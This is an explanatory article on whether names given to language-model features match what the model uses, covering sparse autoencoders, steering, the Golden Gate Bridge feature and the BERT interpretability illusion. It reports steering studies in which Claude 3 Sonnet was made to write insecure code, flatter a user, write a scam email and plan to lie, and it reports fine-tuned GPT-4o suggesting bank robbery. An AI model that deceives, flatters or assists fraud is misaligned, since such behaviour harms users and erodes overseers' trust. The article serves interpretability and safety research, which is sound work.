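# How reliably the names people give to features match what a language model uses

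## What a named feature is and how its name can be tested

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers who study large language models often explain them in terms of *features*. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as representing something, such as Arabic script, errors in computer code, or deception. A large model can yield millions of features, too many to study one at a time, so each gets a short natural-language name, or *label*, which another language model usually writes. People then find features by searching the labels. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users, or to make it deceive them less, searches for "deception" and uses the features whose labels match.

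How far feature names can be trusted depends on how often the feature named for a concept is also the one the model relies on for that concept. People normally name a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. Finding out what the model then does with the feature takes separate experiments.

### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. This vector is the *residual stream*. It begins as an encoding of the token itself, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

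$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each token's vector separately, through units called neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a *logit*. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), following a 2021 account by Elhage and colleagues, treats the residual stream as a shared communication channel. What one layer adds can reach any later layer because the layers' contributions are summed. For the same reason, an experimenter can add or subtract their own vector at any point.

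For a while, researchers tried to name individual neurons, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space and represents more concepts than the space has dimensions. It can do this because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, and because only a few concepts are present in any given piece of text, so the overlaps rarely cause much interference. A neuron is one axis of the space, so it responds a little to every concept whose direction partly aligns with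 that axis.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several different inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two of the inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Responding to two inputs therefore gives the lower loss, even though the toy case involves no superposition. Whatever the cause, neurons are poor units to name because one neuron can respond to several different inputs.

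### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a finished language model's activations in order to pull the superposed directions apart. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, its *dictionary*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their SAE has two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

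$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Here $w_i^{\text{enc}}$ works as a detector, and its product with $x$ is large when $x$ points the same way. The bias $b_i^{\text{enc}}$ sets how large the product must be before the feature fires, and the ReLU function replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

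The vector $d_i$ is the feature's *decoder direction*, the thing it contributes when it is active. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which drives most features to zero on most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, use an activation function with a learned threshold, and they penalise the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

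The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

The SAE's loss has no term for what the language model goes on to write. Bricken and colleagues note that because the SAE is trained only on activations, its features could in principle reflect structure in the training text that is irrelevant to how the network functions, so they tested downstream effects separately. Each feature also has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. People label a feature by looking at when it fires, but they steer with its decoder vector.

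### How a feature gets its label

SAE researchers took their labelling procedure from earlier work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The first step is to run the smaller model over a large body of text and keep the passages on which a given unit fires most strongly, its *top-activating examples*. GPT-4 is given these passages with an activation value beside each token, typically rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It then writes a short explanation of what the passages have in common, which becomes the unit's label.

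To score it, a model that sees only the label and some passages predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$, pooled over all tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the label is enough to predict the firing pattern up to scale, and 0 means it doesn't help. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons got explanations scoring 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus both to write the explanations and to predict activations from them, and found the features significantly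 more interpretable on average. This greater interpretability was a large part of the case for using SAEs.

Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, so later pipelines mostly give a model simpler tasks. In *detection*, the model reads the label and a passage and predicts whether anything in the passage fits the label. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens fit. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active examples the model accepts and the share of inactive examples it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5.

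These scores are less reliable than they look. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalyzed 1,001 fuzzing runs covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The runs were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. The pipeline had cropped active examples so that the peak activation was nearly always on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code because the site had not stored them, but a rule that only counts marks, and does not depend on their exact positions, still scored 0.969.

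Labels do carry information about when features fire. When Chen cut passages from natural text at random offsets, which removes the position cue, one commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. But a high stored score is weak evidence for any particular label until someone compares it with the score that a rule that ignores the label would get on the same items.

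Even a name with a perfect score can leave it unclear what a neuron does in the model. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be raising the chance that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might be keeping count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show which function the neuron has.

### From a label to a handle

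With a labelled dictionary in hand, a researcher or an engineer searches the labels for a concept, takes the closest matches and treats them as the model's handle on that concept, to read it off or to turn it up and down. The step is easy to pass over. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how one can fix a feature's value to change behaviour "given the identification of a feature that likely mediates a behavior of interest". In a label search, that identification rests on the name. A person who takes a feature labelled "coffee" as the model's handle on coffee may be assuming any of four things:

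1. The feature fires on coffee and on nothing else.
2. Removing the feature changes the output.
3. Adding the feature makes the model produce the concept, here talk of coffee.
4. The effect is the same across contexts: in a recipe or a contract, in a short prompt or a long conversation.

The labelling pipeline provides evidence only about the firing claim, and that evidence is uneven. *Precision* (or specificity) is the share of the feature's firings that fall on the concept, and *recall* (or sensitivity) is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. Top-activating examples provide good evidence about precision at high activations but very little about recall, because they leave out the passages where the feature didn't fire. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each firing matched the label on a scale from 0 to 3, and strong activations matched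 well. They found recall harder to quantify because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way.

When a concept has a mechanical definition, one can measure both the precision and the recall of a feature named after it. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that fires on Arabic script, which can be identified by its character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. Recall was incomplete, as the feature missed several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Larger dictionaries divide concepts among features in more troublesome ways, known as splitting and absorption.

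In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested some of these properties separately. One score measures whether text written to fit the label activates the feature, another whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept ("purity"), and another whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. For the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they compared a sample of existing labels with the top tenth by simulation score. The top tenth were barely better on the other firing measures and worse on purity, so choosing labels by simulation score does not protect against polysemantic units.

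### Steering and ablation

Tests of the other claims require changing the model's activity. The simplest form of *steering* adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, $x' = x + c\,d_k$, where $c$ sets the strength. Templeton and colleagues instead *clamp* the feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value $\alpha$ whatever the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. First compute what the SAE failed to reconstruct:

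$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

Then replace $f_k(x)$ by $\alpha$, decode, and add the error back:

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\,f_k = \alpha} + e$$

Every other feature appears in both $\hat{x}_{\,f_k=\alpha}$ and $\hat{x}$, so all of them cancel and the edit comes down to

$$x' = x + \left(\alpha - f_k(x)\right) d_k$$

*Ablation* is the case $\alpha = 0$, which gives $x' = x - f_k(x)\,d_k$.

The error term matters because the reconstruction is a poor copy. If it accounts for 65% of the variance, passing $\hat{x}$ to the next layer discards the other 35% and would alter the output even if no feature were changed. With $e$ added back, setting $\alpha$ to the feature's actual value returns exactly $x$, so any change in the output is due to the feature. But $e$ still contains whatever the SAE missed about coffee, and the sum still contains whatever other features hold, so an ablation that changes nothing may mean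 only that the model has the information elsewhere.

A quicker check, the *logit lens*, doesn't require running the model. It multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, $W_U d_k$, which gives one number per vocabulary token. The tokens with the highest numbers are those the direction pushes the model to write. The Arabic feature's dictionary was trained on MLP activations, so Bricken and colleagues first had to multiply the direction by the MLP's output weights. The top tokens were Arabic characters and fragments of them. They note that this reading can exaggerate a feature's role if the push is too small to matter at the activations that actually occur, or if the feature is active only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. They therefore also ablated the feature, which hurt the model's predictions of Arabic text. The logit lens also skips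 everything the later layers do, which limits its use for features in the middle of a deep network.

### An invented coffee feature

Suppose an SAE on the last layer of a model has a feature labelled "coffee", and we test it on 10,000 passages, 200 of which are about coffee. The feature fires in 190 passages, and 180 of those are about coffee.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{180}{190} \approx 0.95, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{180}{200} = 0.90$$

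This is an excellent label by the standards of the field. A feature for hot drinks in general would have had high recall and low precision, and one for espresso would have had low recall and high precision.

Suppose a passage has just reached the word "coffee", where the feature's activation is 6. Its decoder direction has length 1, and its dot product is 0.25 with the output vector for "shop" and 0.005 with the one for "coffee". If we ignore the normalisation that models apply just before the output matrix, ablating the feature lowers the logit of "shop" by $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$, which divides its odds against an unaffected word by about 4.5. The logit of "coffee" falls by only 0.03. Removing the feature therefore changes the output by making the model worse at completing "coffee shop".

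The next test clamps the feature at 60, ten times that activation, on the prompt "In the morning I always like to have", where it is normally inactive. The logit of "shop" rises by 15 and that of "coffee" by 0.3, and the model starts to write about shops. Over 100 neutral prompts, coffee comes up in four continuations with the feature clamped and in four without the clamp. The name correctly describes when the feature fires, but activating the feature does not make the model write about coffee. An engineer who relied on the name to stop an assistant from recommending coffee would have switched off the wrong feature. The logit lens gives a reason to doubt the name, since its top words for this feature are "shop", "table" and "break".

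### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, gives a general account of why the coffee label fails. It borrows a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational evidence shows that two things vary together. Interventional evidence shows that changing one changes the other, on average, under the conditions tested. Counterfactual evidence shows whether the output for a particular input would have been different if the activation had been different. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. The paper's running example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. If researchers can predict refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but they have not shown whether the layer computes it. If changing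 the activations induces refusals, researchers can control refusal under the tested conditions, but they have not shown that they found *the* refusal mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues place automatic labels on the lowest level of the ladder. A good label predicts when the feature activates on text the labeller has not seen, but this does not establish the feature's causal role. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already tested neuron labels by intervention. Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods allow. That figure needs some care because it depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" to levels of the ladder, and writers may use these verbs loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable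 findings.

Researchers disagree about how much a successful steering experiment proves. Jørgensen and Hansen regard it as the best available check on a name and think it would confirm what may be considered the "ground truth" label. Joshi and colleagues think it identifies only a control handle, since the direction may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally take. The stricter view seems right when the question is what the model itself uses. Templeton and colleagues sometimes clamped a feature at ten times its observed maximum, which puts the network in a state that ordinary text hardly ever produces. The feature may have different effects at its usual strength. Ablation at normal activations tests more directly what the model uses, although redundancy can hide a real dependence.

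One could argue that these concerns don't matter if using a feature produces the intended effect. Joshi and colleagues attribute this position to Nanda and colleagues, who judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same task and fail elsewhere, though they concede that full counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Someone who picks features by name is assuming that the effect holds across contexts. An experimenter can test that assumption only on the prompts, strengths and kinds of text they think to try, and later users will have others.

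## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and other names that held up under steering

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is the best-known case of a name that correctly predicted the effect of steering. Templeton and colleagues found it in the largest of their three dictionaries. The model dates from March 2024 and is several generations behind current ones, but the results remain some of the strongest evidence that a feature's name can correctly describe what the model does with it.

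### How the researchers found the feature and scored its name

The researchers mostly looked for features by running a short prompt about a concept through the model and checking which features were most active on a particular token. They used automatic labels to see quickly what each feature might represent. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one they named after the bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A person looking for "the bridge feature" therefore had several candidates, even though the concept is so concrete. When the most active features responded to punctuation or syntax, the researchers used several prompts and kept only the features that were active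 on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones.

Claude 3 Opus rated how well the label fit roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. A rating of 0 meant that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage, 1 that it was only vaguely related or related to some other part of the passage, 2 that it was loosely related to the highlighted words, and 3 that it cleanly identified them. Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. As a basic check on recall, the researchers gave the model being studied the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, and this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. They chose this feature and three others for detailed scoring because their interpretations were straightforward,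 so the scores don't represent the whole dictionary.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the name describes only the feature's strongest activations. The post argues that the median passage where the feature is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations affect behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. A commenter on the post agrees that removing small activations damages the model's predictions less than removing large ones, but says the small ones still matter.

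The objection seems right that the name poorly describes when the feature is active. If the median passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to its name, flagging every such passage would be wrong at least half the time, though flagging only those with strong activations would help. The objection applies less to steering, which sets the feature far above the range of the weak activations.

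### What happened when they steered

When the researchers clamped the feature at ten times its observed maximum, Sonnet started describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented the same effect to the public. The result could have been different, because the researchers had named the feature only from text on which it was active, and they intervened on prompts where it was not. The invented coffee feature also had an accurate label, but clamping it made the model talk about shops.

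A feature for errors in computer code makes a better case than the bridge feature because the researchers checked whether a narrower name fit before they steered with it. It fired on a misspelled variable in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo feature. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent error. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. If that prompt also ended with a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, although the researchers warn that this last effect depends on the details of the prompt.

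A feature that fires on functions that add numbers showed similar agreement between its name and its effect. It fires even when a function does no addition itself but calls another that does. Clamping it at five times its maximum activation made Sonnet answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explain that the function returned a sum. That answer is hard to account for if the feature responds only to how the code looks.

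The strength of the steering limits what all of these demonstrations can show. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required values outside the feature's observed range. At extreme values, such as 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produces nonsense. They suspect that values outside the range are needed because a feature normally acts together with several related ones, and the experiment changes only one. That is plausible, but the feature's effect at its ordinary strength remains unmeasured.

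The same study reports features relevant to safety. Clamping a feature for insecure code at five times its maximum made Sonnet write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. A feature for sycophantic praise made it flatter a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". A scam-email feature made it write a scam email, which it would ordinarily have refused to do because of its training, and a secrecy feature made it write out a plan to lie to the user.

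The researchers claim, based on these results, that the features influence the model's output in ways consistent with their names. They say many of the features seem plausibly useful for safety, but they don't claim that any of them is. They also don't think the existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is, since a model can represent lying without itself lying. These limits are appropriate. The examples show that a name can predict the kind of effect a feature has, but they were selected, so they don't give a success rate for names in general.

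### The most active features and the most influential ones

Templeton and colleagues also compared how active features were with how much they affected the output. They gave Sonnet an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each feature favoured the correct completion, "Sacramento", over "Albany". Ablating a feature answers this directly but takes a separate run of the model for each one. A cheaper estimate, called *attribution*, uses the gradient of the gap between the two logits:

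$$a_k = f_k(x)\; d_k \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the gap changes as the residual stream moves in any direction. Ablating the feature moves the stream by $-f_k(x)\,d_k$, so $a_k$ estimates how far the gap would shrink without it. The estimate is exact only if the later layers respond linearly.

The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. These match the steps a person would go through to answer the question, so the names look right. But the features would have been hard to find by activity. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, California the 97th and Los Angeles the 162nd. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included three of the ten most active and eight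 of the ten with the highest attribution. Across this prompt and one about a man's feelings, ablation effects had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation.

A second prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This is expected if the names are correct, because the state no longer matters. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the same method found features that mainly concerned the wording of the input or output. Still, on these prompts, strong activity was a poor guide to influence even among features whose names were accurate, which is a problem for anyone who chooses features by what they fire on.

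### Anthropic's test on social bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, measured the effects of steering rather than relying on striking examples. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, testing each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They chose the features by what activated them. They measured general knowledge with two benchmarks, social bias with the question-answering benchmark BBQ, and political opinions with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

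For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's knowledge scores, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. If these factors are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier study, then the clamp that made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside the range. Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example of the damage, in which the model completes a sentence about a nurse while the researchers turn up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". At 0, the model uses both "he" and "she". At 5, it uses "she" and adds that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it no longer mentions the nurse and writes about elementary school teachers instead.

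Within the safe range, many names gave good predictions. Raising the feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising the one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47% (both apparently in percentage points). The features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores on all nine of BBQ's dimensions, although the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on the same benchmark.

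Other effects were harder to predict from the labels. The "Gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10%, which might surprise someone who took "awareness" to mean that the feature would reduce bias. It raised the age bias score even more, by 13%. On the immigration questions, the anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. An engineer who relied on the labels to choose a feature for influencing answers on immigration would have picked the weaker of the two.

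Part of the trouble is that, according to Anthropic, labels capture the subject of the text on which a feature fires but don't show which way the feature pushes the output. For example, the full label of the immigration feature concerns immigrants taking jobs from native workers, but text on that topic may endorse the claim, report it or reject it. Anthropic also says there is no inherent reason for the context in which a feature fires to correspond to its effect on the output.

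Not all of the off-target effects are evidence against the names. When the researchers prompted the model to be generally in favour of abortion rights, it gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.45% when they prompted it to be generally against abortion. The pattern isn't consistent, since a *strongly* pro-abortion-rights prompt gave 40.85%. Still, the link between the two issues appears without any steering, so the anti-abortion feature may be an accurately named part of a model in which political views are connected. Even if the name is accurate, the engineer couldn't predict from it that steering the feature would also change answers about immigration.

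The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its estimates are noisy because it used ten samples per question. But it does test whether steering a feature produces the targeted effect people want from its name, at a usable strength. The results were mixed, and Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. Later benchmarks compare steering methods more systematically.

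### OpenAI's persona features: test first, name afterwards

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the procedure in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o, also now an old model, answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers looked for the features responsible in a dictionary of 2.1 million, trained on the GPT-4o base model.

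They began by measuring how much each feature's average activation changed after fine-tuning, over 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misaligned behaviour:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i(\text{fine-tuned model}) - \bar{f}_i(\text{original model})$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried a range of strengths and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Steering with the ten features that remained could make the original model misaligned, and steering against them could suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

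Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten features only after this, using top-activating documents, automatic explanations and the logit lens. The table lists the names they chose, in the order of the first ranking. The features in the top four rows steered misalignment most strongly. The last column comes from a second ranking, which used examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

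| Name given after testing | Rank by increase on the 44 prompts | Rank by increase on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | outside the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction/narration | 401 | 573 |
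| First person narrative | 573 | outside the top 1,000 |

Someone searching labels for "misaligned" or "harmful" might have found the toxic persona, but they probably wouldn't have searched for "understatement" or "first person narrative". The order of naming and testing matters mainly because researchers who name features first test only those whose names seem relevant, and miss influential ones with unpromising names. If Anthropic had ranked its features by their effect on immigration answers, the anti-abortion feature would have ranked above the immigration one, whatever their labels.

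The order also changes the effect of a wrong name. If people select a feature by its name, a wrong name gives them the wrong feature, but if they select it by its effect, only the explanation is wrong and the feature still does what it did in the test. A name written after testing can also draw on the test results. For the toxic persona, the evidence included the steered model's answers, which read like those of a comically evil character, and the documents on which the feature fired, which were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers also checked the name using jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The feature's peak activation separated jailbreaks that give the model a transgressive persona from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

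Testing first also has problems. Choosing the best ten of 1,000 features and reporting their scores on the same 44 prompts tends to exaggerate their effects. Wang and colleagues partly address this by using a broader set of prompts, on which the features had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas the sarcasm/satire feature could cause factual errors. The names also remain interpretations, because steering alone doesn't show whether a feature that makes a model misaligned represents a villain, a tone of voice or a kind of website.

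Another doubt is whether features picked from misaligned models cause the misalignment or merely describe it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this as a gap in earlier work. It extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random controls. The objection applies only in part to Wang and colleagues, who picked their features by looking at misaligned models but took them from a dictionary trained on the base model. They also found that steering the original model with the toxic persona reduced its loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets. Fine-tuning on that data can therefore lower the loss directly by strengthening the feature, which makes a causal role more credible.

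Follow-up work mostly supports the method. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning in the same way. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to near their original rates. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features whose activation *fell* most after fine-tuning. Turning some of these up re-aligned the misaligned models, but turning down many of the features that did this best did little to misalign the original model. A name based on what a feature does when turned up may therefore mislead someone who plans to turn it down.

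The largest limitation is that the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and could grade it automatically. Ranking features on the fine-tuning data, which didn't require that knowledge, still placed the four most influential ones in the top 100, so an auditor reading down the list would have found them early. But the steering test only works with a behaviour to measure, so an auditor looking for an unknown problem would have to decide from the names which of the hundred to worry about.

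## BERT's neuron 221 and names that change with the dataset

When people name a feature from its top-activating examples, the name depends on the text they searched for those examples. BERT is a Google language model that people use mainly to turn text into vectors rather than to write it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that one of its neurons seemed to stand for song titles, dated historical events or something else, depending on which sentences the researchers gave the model.

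### How the experiment worked

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the standard "base" version of BERT, with no fine-tuning. They represented each sentence by the final layer's vector at a marker that BERT places at the start of its input. The vector has 768 entries, and they treated each entry as a neuron. They then picked neurons at random and read the ten sentences in each dataset on which a neuron was most active. The paper gives examples for neuron 221 from three of the datasets:

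| Dataset | Sentences | What the top examples for neuron 221 share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means and put its title in quotation marks |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report historical events and begin with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

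The fourth dataset was a random sample of Wikipedia. Someone who saw only one row of this table would have had a reasonable label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

To find out how general the effect was, the researchers had two people mark any pattern they saw in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

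The researchers also tried random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets. Random directions were therefore as easy to name as neurons, so being able to name a direction easily is weak evidence that the model uses that direction as a unit.

The samples were small, with 25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions. The annotators' standards also differed widely, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. But annotators who see patterns too readily would also see them in random sentences, so their leniency can't explain most of the gap between 14% and 80%.

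### One direction through two clouds of text

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error but mostly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours and tend to share a theme.

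Suppose, in a two-dimensional version, that the Quora questions form a round cloud centred on (0, 5) and the Wikipedia sentences form another centred on (0, −5), each with a radius of 3. The neuron points along the first axis, so a sentence's activation is its first coordinate. The questions with the highest activations, near (3, 5), happen to be about songs, and the Wikipedia sentences with the highest activations, near (3, −5), happen to begin with dates. Both groups have an activation of about 3 even though they are 10 units apart. Someone labelling the neuron from the questions would write "meanings of songs", and someone labelling it from Wikipedia would write "dated events".

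Pooling the two datasets might not reveal the problem. If the cloud of questions lay one unit further east, the song questions would have activations of about 4, and all ten top sentences would be about songs.

The paper distinguishes three ways in which a model may represent a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. If music were global and its direction were east, then moving east from any point in either cloud would lead to more sentences about music.
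- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region one dataset occupies. Moving east would lead to more music among the questions but not among the Wikipedia sentences.
- A *local* concept is a cluster with no direction. The song questions sit together at the eastern edge of their cloud, but the questions don't become steadily more musical on the way there.

To look for directions that work across datasets, the researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation. They then checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of the neuron–token pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets. That is more than the 0.5% or so expected if passing in one dataset were unrelated to passing in another,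 so some directions do seem to work across datasets. But most trends found in one dataset did not hold in all the others. The tokens with the most consistent trends were a quotation mark and common words such as "can" and "is", not the kinds of concepts people usually want to find.

The evidence for local clusters is weaker. The researchers scored how closely the similarities among a direction's top sentences matched those sentences' similarities to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a meaning and 0.010 for the others. Both scores are low, and the difference between them was statistically significant overall but not in two of the four datasets.

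The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest, and again when they removed the furthest 10%. These outliers might have explained the effect, because the furthest 1% accounted for 48% of all top activations in that dataset.

### SAE labels on text the labeller did not see

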